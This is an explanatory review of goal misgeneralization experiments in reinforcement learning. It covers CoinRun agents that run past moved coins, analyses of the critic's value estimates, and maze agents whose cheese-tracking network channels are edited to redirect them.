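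Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent may take more coins than the baseline simply because it learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which lets it pass more coins. The share of coins taken is the chance of getting as far as the coin multiplied by the chance of touching it on the way past. If the trained agent and the baseline touch the same share of the coins they pass, the trained agent needs to get as far as the coin only 59.13 / 55.50 ≈ 1.065 times as often to explain the gap. An agent with good survival skills would probably beat random movement by more than 6.5 percent, so the trained agent may touch a smaller share of the coins it passes, perhaps because jumping over hazards also takes it over coins.

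The two players differ in nearly everything they do, so the gap between them can't show whether the agent has a slight interest in coins. Shah and colleagues kept the player the same and found almost no effect, which makes survival the more likely explanation for the gap. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own proprietary algorithm, which benefits from comparison with a standard agent that ignores coins, but the independent replication supports them on this point. Their percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

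An agent might also notice the misplaced coin without acting on it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of this in a PPO agent on 1,000 levels. They let an expert take over whenever the agent's uncertainty about which action to take exceeded a threshold taken from training. A coin in the middle of the level rarely triggered a takeover, although the agent had never seen one there. Its uncertainty rose mostly at the far right wall.

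A further experiment by Trinh and colleagues casts doubt on one of their interpretations, that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. They trained two networks to decide at each step whether the expert should take over, one using the game picture and the other using the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. The network using the picture called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network using the agent's internal activity called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1 percent) than without one (13.4 percent), and its calls tended to come near ledges.

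Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin. If that is right, the agent could not detect that a coin was missing at the wall either. A simpler explanation for its uncertainty there is that successful training episodes ended at the coin, so training contained few images of the agent standing against a bare wall. But their conclusion may be too strong. Many of the coins in these levels lay on ledges, so calling the expert near ledges worked well, and training may not have pushed the second network to use whatever information about coins was available. An earlier layer could also represent the coin.

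Still, the combined evidence suggests that the coin has little or no influence on what the agent does. Saying that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin would be misleading, because a preference requires some response to both.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The agent's indifference to coins is easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the error much less common, and larger shares lowered it further. One reader of the post by jbkjr and Langosco pointed out that 2 percent cut the frequency of the error to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and suggested that these agents had learned to do something more complicated than running right but were not yet good at it.

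Shah and colleagues got a similar result by widening the area where the coin could appear. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one.

Both results show that these networks can learn to find and respond to a coin. When the coin was always at the end, doing so brought the agent no more reward than running right, so training did not reinforce it. This fits the general explanation that a proxy can survive training when situations that expose it are rare enough, although here a rate of 2 percent was enough to make a large difference.

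The results of training on moved coins do not show what drove the original agent. This training produces a different network, and it would penalize any of three possible causes, whether a rule of running right, an estimate that the right-hand end is valuable, or a goal of getting there. The results also do not show that the corrected agents have the goal of collecting coins in the strict sense, since they may have acquired an extra rule for approaching a coin when one is visible.

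### The end wall that let the agent through

In normal levels, an agent that moves right also reaches the end wall. To separate moving right from seeking the wall, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes, and every time it went through and continued to the right. The true rate of stopping is therefore probably below about 2.6 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval).

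Langosco and colleagues take this result as evidence that the agent's objective is better described as "move right" than "move to the wall". The result counts strongly against a goal of being at the wall, because an agent with that goal should stop there or come back. It is weaker evidence against a goal of touching the wall, which the agent would have achieved on its way through. Since training episodes ended at the coin beside the wall, the agent never learned what to do afterwards, and continuing right may simply be what this network does when nothing in the picture triggers another action. The test also showed a mismatch between the actor and the critic, since the actor kept moving right past the wall even though the critic's prediction was highest just before it.

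The post by jbkjr and Langosco describes the agent both as having learned to "reach the far right end of the level" and as following the simple policy of moving as far right as possible. These descriptions differ because reaching the end is an outcome that an agent could in principle pursue by many different means, while an agent that moves right whatever the result has a habit. The post classifies the policy of moving right as an "action space proxy", meaning a way of acting that stands in for the reward. Jacob Hilton, who commented on the post, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level instead of the coin. The experiments support his view that the agent isn't trying to get the coin, but they don't settle whether it is trying to reach the end of the level or moving right out of habit.

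### A rule for moving right or a goal of getting there

The agent's success on new levels rules out a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory, so they already could not have followed a timed sequence of actions. The network that Shah and colleagues used could in principle store one, but they tested it on levels outside its training set, where such a sequence would soon have run the agent into a pit or a monster.

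A set of stimulus-response rules explains all the behaviour so far. The agent moves right by default, jumps when a gap or a saw is ahead, and holds back when a monster is close. An agent following these rules would run past a coin, go through a permeable wall, and keep jumping for a long time against a solid one. The rules would also explain why, on a level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the standard agent stayed on the left and never got past a group of monsters. Its default response and its avoidance response may have cancelled each other out.

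A goal of being as far right as possible explains the same observations. An agent with this goal would also ignore the coin, go through the wall, and stay at the right-hand edge. Its failure to pass the monsters would reflect caution or a lack of skill. Behavior on normal CoinRun levels can't distinguish this goal from the rules, because moving right is almost always the best way to get to the right. The agent has shown that it can vary its jumps and timing, but it has not had to move left first to get further right.

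For the outdated-value explanation to be right, the actor itself would have to contain an estimate of reward, and none of the behavioural results is evidence for or against its having one.

The stimulus-response rules are the simpler explanation, since they require the network to represent only what is directly ahead. But simplicity is weak evidence of what a network with many layers has learned, and some easy tests could provide better evidence.

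### Mirrored levels, detours and an end on the left

Three changes to the levels would make the explanations predict different actions. In a mirrored level, the agent starts at the right and the end is at the left. In a detour level, the end is on the right as usual, but the agent must first go left to reach it. In a left-end level, the agent starts in the middle, with the end visible on its left and open ground on its right. Nobody appears to have published any of these tests on a CoinRun agent.

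| Level | Rule: go right, avoid obstacles | Goal: be as far right as possible | Goal: reach the end, wherever it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | Stays near the start, pushing right | Stays near the start | Crosses the level to the left |
| Detour | Pushes against the barrier | Goes left, then right to the end | Goes left, then right to the end |
| Left end | Runs right | Runs right | Runs left |

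The detour level is the most valuable test because it is the only one that distinguishes the rule from the goal of being as far right as possible. Suppose a wall too high to jump stands to the agent's right, and six steps to the agent's left a ledge leads up to a platform that passes over the wall. For an agent without memory, the whole detour has to fit on one screen. Otherwise, once the wall is off screen, the agent sees only open ground and has no indication that it should keep going left. The agents with memory that Shah and colleagues trained would be better subjects for longer detours.

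Because the agent samples its actions, it will sometimes step left by chance. If the probability of this is 5 percent at each step, the probability of six left steps in a row is 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million. Chance would therefore be a very unlikely explanation for repeated success, but a learned rule for backing away from high walls could still explain it. A control level with the same wall and no ledge would help to detect such a rule, because a rule triggered by the wall alone would make the agent back away in both levels. If the agent went left only when the ledge offered a way over the wall, and did so with differently shaped detours, this would be good evidence that it was choosing its actions as a means of getting to the right.

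If the agent failed, the experimenters would have to show that it had the necessary skills. They could start it on the ledge and see whether it reached the end. They could also test an agent trained with randomly placed coins, which would have had some reason to move left, on the same levels with a coin at the end. The game does allow an agent to turn around. After Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent further on levels with moved coins, it went back for the coin in the same situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

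OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes a variant called CoinRun-Platforms that comes close to a detour test. Coins are scattered across the level, and the agent occasionally has to retrace its steps to collect them. But training in this variant rewards turning back, so we would learn little from it about an agent that had only ever needed to run right.

Mirrored levels are easy to make but hard to interpret. If experimenters flip only the picture, the action for moving right still takes the agent toward the end of the level, so an agent that always chooses that action would succeed. They also have to relabel the actions so that "right" moves the agent right on the screen. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a test of this kind for Atari games, in which agents trained on normal frames play on horizontally flipped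 ones with relabelled actions.

Flipping or rotating the picture can also destroy an agent's skills. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) reports that standard MuZero, an agent that plans using a learned model of the game, performed significantly worse on rotated versions of its training maps. Since even an agent that plans can fail such a test, failure would not be evidence of a habit. In CoinRun, an agent at the start of a mirrored level may also have a tall, left-facing wall next to it, which looks like the end of a normal level. If the agent stayed there, it might be following a rule to go right or responding to a familiar landmark. Success would be more informative, because an agent that crossed the level to the left while avoiding obstacles could not be following a rule to go right.

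Left-end levels avoid some of these problems, since the agent can see both options and the obstacles can stay as they were. A recent study of mazes offers a method for scoring the choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score s and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as follows:

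P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73 percent of the time. If B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88 percent of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, the model correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of cases, although training had not required the agents to choose coherently between unfamiliar pairs.

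A test in CoinRun could have the agent choose between two options at a time from an end wall, a coin and open ground, with each pair shown in both left-right arrangements. If the agent goes right in 98 of 100 levels regardless of what is there, the side explains almost all of its choices. If it goes to the end wall on either side, it is responding to the wall. Consistent choices would not prove that it has a goal, because stimulus-response rules of different strengths could also produce them. The detour test would still be needed to show whether the agent changes how it reaches a target when its route is blocked.

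The maze agents' training required them to move in every direction, but a CoinRun agent might run right only because it never learned to run left competently. Extra training in running left could remove this uncertainty, but it could also change what the agent pursues. Brown and Young found that preferences from one stage of training persisted through a second and influenced the preferences formed then. It would therefore be safer to teach the agent to run left in levels without a coin or an end wall, using an unrelated object as the reward, and then check that it still behaves as before in normal levels.

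## CoinRun: what the agent's value estimate responds to

If the CoinRun agent runs to the end of a level because of an outdated value estimate, some estimate inside it should be high there even when the coin is elsewhere. The critic is the obvious place to look, since experimenters can read its prediction for any frame. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported only what the agents did, but the 2022 version of the study also measured the critic.

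Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value rose at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

We can conclude little from the rise in the value estimate alone. The reward was always at the end of the level during training, so an accurate estimate had to rise as the agent approached the end.

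The comparison with and without a coin is more informative. Once the agent has run past a coin and reached the end wall, it will earn nothing more unless it turns back, so an accurate prediction there is close to 0. The coin is missing from the picture, so a critic that relied on it could have lowered its prediction sharply.

In the middle of a level, the same comparison could miss a small effect. This agent nearly always succeeded in training, so its predicted value is already high before a coin appears, and the coin can raise it only slightly. Images with and without a coin may also differ in other ways, such as the number of enemies.

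### Attribution maps and their signs

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps to find out which parts of the picture affect the critic's predicted value. For each pixel, they calculated a gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted value responds to a very small change in that pixel. They averaged the gradients over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value, and blurred it. Blue marked a positive influence on the predicted value and red a negative one.

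In both training and test levels, the end wall received a large attribution, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The signs of the attributions made less sense, because a buzzsaw, which kills the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the predicted value. Langosco and colleagues therefore relied only on the size of the attributions and concluded that the end wall seems to affect the critic's value estimate more than the coin does, but that the coin may have some effect.

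*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in an earlier CoinRun agent. It suggests that a feature's contribution to the value estimate can have an unexpected sign because some features nearly always appear together. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and ignore the coin. All three give the same prediction in training levels.

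| How the critic divides the credit | Coin and wall together | Wall alone | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The original training levels always put the coin and the wall together, so the reward could not favour one row over another. The results for the 950 images look most like the last row.

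Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes. If the critic's response to a wall is already at its maximum, altering one pixel has no effect, even though removing the whole wall might lower the prediction a lot. Hilton and colleagues reduced this problem by adding up the critic's sensitivity as they scaled the activity of a hidden layer from zero to its actual level. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) cites work by Atrey and colleagues showing that sensitivity maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour, and that experimenters also need to change the scene and see what happens.

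### Critics that do respond to objects

The critic that Hilton and colleagues examined responded to coins. They trained a memoryless PPO agent on the original version of CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues, and coins usually had a positive attribution. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The network responded to it as if it were a coin, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

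This may not conflict with the later result. The false coin was beside a wall, so the jump does not show how the critic would value a coin alone. The part of the network that detected coins also responded to a small square in the corner of the picture that turns white when the agent runs right at full speed. Since coins never appeared in the left half of the picture, the network never had to recognize one behind the agent.

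Researchers later tested the same network on levels with moved coins. The agent ran past the coins to the end of the level, and the coins generally no longer had a positive attribution. But these levels came from a newer version of the game, which lacked the speed squares that the network had seen in training, so the coins' position was not the only change.

A cleaner method is to change one thing in a frame and compare the critic's predictions. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Collecting a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and left out states where the agent already had the materials to make a pickaxe. The critic gave the highest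 value to the version with both items in 95.61 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from random rankings. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67 percent.

A PPO critic can therefore learn that an object is valuable only under certain conditions. The Crafter critic probably learned this because the agent saw diamonds both with and without the pickaxe. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin was always next to the end wall during training.

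The same method would work in CoinRun with four versions of one frame, showing both the wall and the coin, only the wall, only the coin, or neither. It would also reveal whether the critic values the coin only when it is next to a wall, a pattern that the average over 950 images could hide.

### Outdated or misattributed

A prediction can be wrong after a change in two ways. Suppose a café fills up every Friday, when a ferry docks. If the owner expects the ferry to bring customers, and the passengers start eating on board, the expectation is outdated, because it was right until the passengers changed their habits. If the owner expects customers because it is Friday, and the ferry moves to Tuesday, the expectation is misattributed. The owner was wrong about the cause from the start, but the prediction still came true as long as the ferry came on Fridays.

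The evidence from CoinRun points to misattribution. The reward rule stayed the same at test, so a critic that credited the coin would have made good predictions both before and after the coin was moved. Training also rarely showed a bare end wall, so the critic had almost no earlier estimate of one that could have become outdated.

The CoinRun critic receives the whole picture, which shows whether there is a coin at the end of the level. Its estimate could still be called outdated if we described the situation more coarsely, since "the end of the level is worth about 10" was true in every training level and became false when the coin moved. But that description would be right only for a critic that received nothing except the agent's position.

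To produce a clearly outdated estimate, an experimenter would leave the coin at the end wall but stop rewarding the agent for touching it. The frames would look the same as in training, so the critic would make the same predictions, which were correct during training but would now be wrong.

It is less certain why the critic came to associate the wall with reward. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler or easier to predict than the real source of reward. In mazes, Brown and Young found that agents generalized more by an object's shape than by its colour, and that if an agent already valued one feature of its target, the other features gained less value in later training. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun. If the critic already predicts 9 of the 10 points when it sees the wall, it can learn about the coin only from the remaining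 error of 1. But Brown and Young measured which objects their agents chose, not what a critic predicted.

A direct test would be to train an agent first with coins in random places and then with coins only at the end. If early learning protects the coin's share of the credit, the critic should still respond to a coin on its own. The test would need several training runs, because chance can also influence which feature an agent uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

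### A peak that the actor runs past

A high prediction at the end of a level would explain the agent's behaviour only if the actor followed it. In the permeable wall test, the critic's prediction peaks just to the left of the wall, but the actor goes through the wall and continues to the right.

The agent did not stop beside the wall or return to it after overshooting. A player that always moved towards the highest prediction would have done one or the other if the prediction were, say, 9.9 beside the wall and 8 beyond it.

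The actor does not use the critic's output, but it could have learned a similar estimate in its own layers. The wall result is also evidence against this, at least for an estimate that peaks in the same place as the critic's. An estimate inside the actor that kept rising to the right would still fit the behaviour. Neither the actor's output nor the critic's was trained on what lies beyond the wall, so the mismatch between them shows that they generalize differently but is only weak evidence of how they are related in familiar levels.

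In Crafter, the critic's estimates match the actor's behavior more often, but not always. Naderi and colleagues found that 69 percent of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, which ends the game without a penalty. Just before this, the critic predicted a negative future reward in 71.84 percent of cases, so by its estimate, ending the game was better than continuing. In the other 28 percent or so, the agent walked into lava although the critic did not predict a loss. Some of these cases may have been accidents. Even when the critic's estimates and the actor's behavior match, this may be because both were learned from the same rewards.

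An experimenter could also remove the wall from the network's internal representation. Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to suppress a feature that detected buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to other hazards barely changed. Their network also had a feature for long, left-facing walls. If suppressing that feature removed the critic's peak but the agent still ran to the end, the actor would not depend on it. The edit would probably remove only part of the wall's representation, since making buzzsaws invisible raised losses to them much further, to 32.20 percent.

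### How past estimates could have shaped the actor

The critic still had a large influence on the actor during training. The version of PPO that Langosco and colleagues used scores an action by adding up the prediction errors that follow it, with less weight on later errors. With their settings, the weight is multiplied by 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949, at each step, so the reward from a coin a hundred steps later gets a weight of 0.949¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5 percent. So an action early in a level was reinforced almost entirely because the critic's predictions rose soon afterwards.

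Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, show how a critic can affect learning even when it serves only as a baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from the reward. For example, three actions might pay 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the agent cannot tell the environments apart and tries all actions equally often, a shared critic predicts the overall average, 0.5. Even the worst action in the easy environment then beats the prediction by 0.1 and becomes more likely, while the best action in the hard environment falls 0.1 short and becomes less likely.

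These errors cancel out when averaged over many samples from the same policy. Liu and colleagues prove that in this simple setting the agent still eventually learns the best action. But it takes a different path to get there, and practical training stops after a limited time. Across 16 games that include CoinRun, giving the critic separate outputs for different levels raised the average normalized score on new levels by 40.8 percent. This shows that the critic affects what an actor learns, although the experiment did not test which goal the actor generalizes to.

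When the coin was always at the wall, a critic that relied on the coin and one that relied on the wall could make the same predictions and so reinforce the same actions. The critic's misattribution therefore doesn't show that it taught the actor to ignore coins. The actor's training was ambiguous in the same way, because running right brought the actor to the coin whether or not it responded to the coin.

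Because the actor and critic share layers, learning to predict value from the wall could also have made wall-detecting features more available to the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents trained on this family of games with either shared or separate layers. Compared with shared features, the separate actor's features contained 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in and 37 percent more about future reward. The separate critic's features contained 35 percent more information about the level. An actor's features can therefore contain information about value even when it shares no layers with a critic, though this does not show that the actor uses that information to choose actions.

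Training the CoinRun agent with separate layers for the actor and the critic would show whether sharing layers affects the actor's behavior. If the actor still ran past moved coins, the critic's influence on shared features could not be the explanation. However, the critic would still have shaped the actor through the prediction errors.

Turning learning back on at the permeable wall would also let the critic influence the actor again. With the numbers assumed above, going through the wall gives an error of 0.999 × 8 − 9.9, or about −1.9, while staying beside it gives about −0.01. The actor might at first learn to stop at the wall, where the value estimate peaks, although this peak did not affect its actions while its weights were frozen. The peak should later fall as the critic learns that no reward comes.

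### An agent that acts on its values

A comparison with an agent whose choices do depend directly on stored values is missing. One could train a Q-learning agent on the same CoinRun levels, then test whether it runs past moved coins and whether it stops where its value estimate peaks, beside a permeable wall.

Q-learning gives values to actions, and in training, moving right when next to the end wall led to the coin. If the wall is permeable, the agent may go through it because "right" still has the highest value in the last familiar frame. Experimenters should record the value of every action at each position and check whether the agent turns back if the highest of these values drops once it is past the wall.

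The two agents could also differ because of how they learned. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that methods such as PPO avoid some of the problems that arise when a network learns from its own later predictions. If so, a Q-learning agent might generalize differently for reasons unrelated to how it chooses actions.

Reusing the existing critic would make the test better controlled. At each position, a program could use the game's simulator to try every short sequence of actions, score the resulting frames with the critic, and take the first action of the best sequence. This player would have the same critic as the original agent but would choose its actions using the critic's predictions. If it stopped beside the permeable wall while the original actor went through, the difference could come only from how the two choose their actions.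 If both went through, the critic's peak would be too small or too unreliable to guide even a player that follows it, and the mismatch would be weaker evidence about the actor.

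## Two maze agents: looking inside the network

An agent nearly always has to run right to reach the end of a CoinRun level, so researchers can rarely tell from the game whether it could get there another way. In a maze, the path to a corner twists and sometimes leads away from it. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze and others to find a yellow line. Other researchers have since looked inside a cheese agent's network and trained more than 1,000 simplified versions of the line agent.

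The cheese agent appears on screen as a mouse. It starts at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Like the CoinRun agent, it has no memory, but it sees the whole maze in every frame. In the simplest version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere during testing, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

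These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares, and it often includes steps down or to the left. An agent that went up or right whenever possible would get stuck in dead ends. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) looked at individual choices by one of these maze networks. In a maze without cheese, the network went up with a probability of over 80 percent, which on its own could be a habit of going up. But when it could go up or left, and left led toward its destination, it went left with a probability of 96 percent. Each result comes from a single maze, but both fit the agent's general success at reaching the corner, which a habit of moving in one direction cannot explain.

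### A corner that was only a rough guide

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right, which ranged from the single corner square to an area 15 squares wide. Turner, who examined several of these networks in 2023, reports that the agent trained with the one-square region never goes out of its way for cheese, which it could ignore throughout training without losing reward. That agent is therefore of little use for studying what makes an agent choose between corner and cheese.

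The agent trained with a 5×5 region is more informative. In all but the smallest mazes, that region has at least nine free squares, so an agent that went to the corner square and stayed there would have missed the cheese in most episodes. This agent learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its network must respond to the cheese in some way. At test, it still often goes to the corner instead of the cheese, even though the corner was only a rough guide to the reward in training. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, who found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

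Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose the 5×5 agent for detailed study in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The team had already described its first results in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). One commenter on the post argues that the agent's behaviour contradicts a common picture of reinforcement learning, in which training selects the policy that earns the most reward and other influences only break ties. On that picture, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, because going to the top right region does not earn the reward by itself.

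This is right about the corner as a goal on its own. But the cheese was always in the top right during training, so an agent that headed there until the cheese was close, and then went to the cheese, would have earned almost the full reward. Training would therefore have barely favored heading for the cheese from the start over this policy.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the 5×5 region and the agent faced a forced choice, meaning that at some junction the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time.

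They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze, using logistic regression, a method that turns several measurements into the probability of one of two outcomes. Three distances were reliably useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the junction to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese

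The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The agent samples its actions, so part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while removing either of the others lowered it only to about 82 percent. In one maze in the blog post, the agent took a four-square detour to the cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it would not take a two-square detour. If the agent had valued the cheese at a fixed amount, it should have been more willing to take the shorter detour.

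The influence of straight-line distance is also odd for an agent that plans. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, so a wall between the agent and nearby cheese should matter a great deal. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The effect of straight-line distance is less secure than the other results. They repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, including this one, with about 550 mazes for each. In all 13, the agent was less likely to go for cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps away. Greater straight-line distance from the junction had the same effect in only nine networks, no effect in three and a slight opposite effect in one.

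Two of the three explanations could account for these patterns. In training, reward came only from cheese near the corner. If the network contains an estimate of reward, that estimate may be lower for cheese in unfamiliar places. A response triggered by the sight of cheese could also weaken as the scene becomes less like those in training. A single goal of reaching the cheese fits less well, since the agent often goes elsewhere despite having a clear route to the cheese.

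### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network passes each frame through 15 convolutional layers, which turn the picture into a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel keeps the rough layout of the picture, so a high number in its upper left reflects something in the upper left of the maze. About halfway through, there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, called activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues watched how the activations changed when the cheese moved and picked out eleven channels whose positive values follow the cheese.

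To test whether these channels affect the agent's behaviour, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the eleven grids, and pasted them in while the network processed the first maze. If the grids carry only the position of the cheese, grids from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change its behaviour. Grids from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

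Across 200 mazes, grids from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's preferred action at the junction in 40 percent of cases. With the cheese in the same place, the figure was 11 percent. The best move at a junction is often the same for two different cheese positions, so we should not expect the first figure to be close to 100 percent. The 11 percent shows that the channels carry more than the position of the cheese.

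A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

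Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70 percent of that effect was present even when the cheese stayed in the same place, and Mini and colleagues admit they expected a clearer result. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. Averaging over every square also hides large changes at a few important junctions.

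### Redirecting the agent

If the channels guide the agent to the cheese, editing them should send it elsewhere. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese.

The edited agent sometimes ignored the false target, especially when it was far from the path to the top right corner, just as the normal agent sometimes ignores cheese. In the discussion under the post, one team member guessed, without measuring it, that edits in the largest mazes would work about half the time for the top left and 14 percent of the time for the bottom right.

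To compare different edits, the team scored each target by the probabilities of the steps on the direct route to it. For a route of t steps with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For example, a route of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a score of about 0.62. Scoring routes this way makes short and long ones comparable, but the score is not a success rate. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when it edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step route with the same probability at every step, an agent with these scores would have only a 1.3 or 2.6 percent chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wrong or wasted step, though it could still arrive after a few mistakes.

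Real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

The successful edits are good evidence that the agent doesn't rely on a large collection of separate responses such as "at this kind of junction, turn left". Changing one activation altered the agent's choices at many squares, and together those choices formed a route to a new place. The later layers apparently compute which way to go from a marked position and the layout of the walls. The agent therefore seems to adapt its means as the definition of a misgeneralized goal requires, at least for targets near its usual path.

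But these edits concern the cheese, the agent's intended target. They show that part of the network handles the cheese competently, and don't explain why the agent so often goes to the corner instead.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A reader of the post raised the further objection that channel 55, which the team described as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, if moving a restaurant's pin on a tourist's map sends the tourist to the wrong street, the pin must have guided the walk, but it doesn't explain why the tourist wanted to eat.

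Another experiment by the team supports this reading. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations throughout the maze, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. The subtraction could have removed either a desire for cheese or the ability to detect it.

Two details suggest that subtracting the cheese vector blinds the agent to the cheese rather than removing its desire for it. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, whereas removing a desire should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector also failed to make the agent seek cheese more often. This would be surprising if the vector set the strength of a desire, but it makes sense if the vector represents "there is cheese here", since the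 agent can already see the cheese. In most of the mazes that the team shows, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in a few the agent behaved differently.

The team gave two replies to the objection. One was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target that normally follows the cheese. Under this definition, changing where the agent locates the cheese changes its motivation. They expect any motivation to consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation when examined one at a time. The definition is reasonable, but it removes the distinction the reader was asking about.

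The other reply cited evidence that several channels encode the position of the cheese and seem to encourage its pursuit under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels were just a shared record of where the cheese is, we might expect the rest of the network to use them all in the same way.

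The reader answered that the distinction would matter more in a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a false belief in ways nobody can foresee, so editing its beliefs would not reliably control what kind of thing it does. Editing its values might give that control, if a separable part of the agent contains them. The team member agreed and said the main purpose of the work was to understand how learned motivation is structured.

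Redirection also leaves open whether the agent values cheese for the reward it predicts or pursues cheese for its own sake, because the agent would move toward a false cheese position in either case. An experimenter could look for an edit that makes the agent ignore cheese anywhere in the maze, then check whether later layers still contain the cheese's position. If they do, the edit would have changed something more like a value or a desire than a belief.

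### Several goals in competition

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals that depend on context. Their work grew out of shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent separate goals, each active in situations like those in which it was rewarded. On this view, the cheese goal is strong when the cheese is close to the agent or to the top right corner, and otherwise the agent tends to go to the corner.

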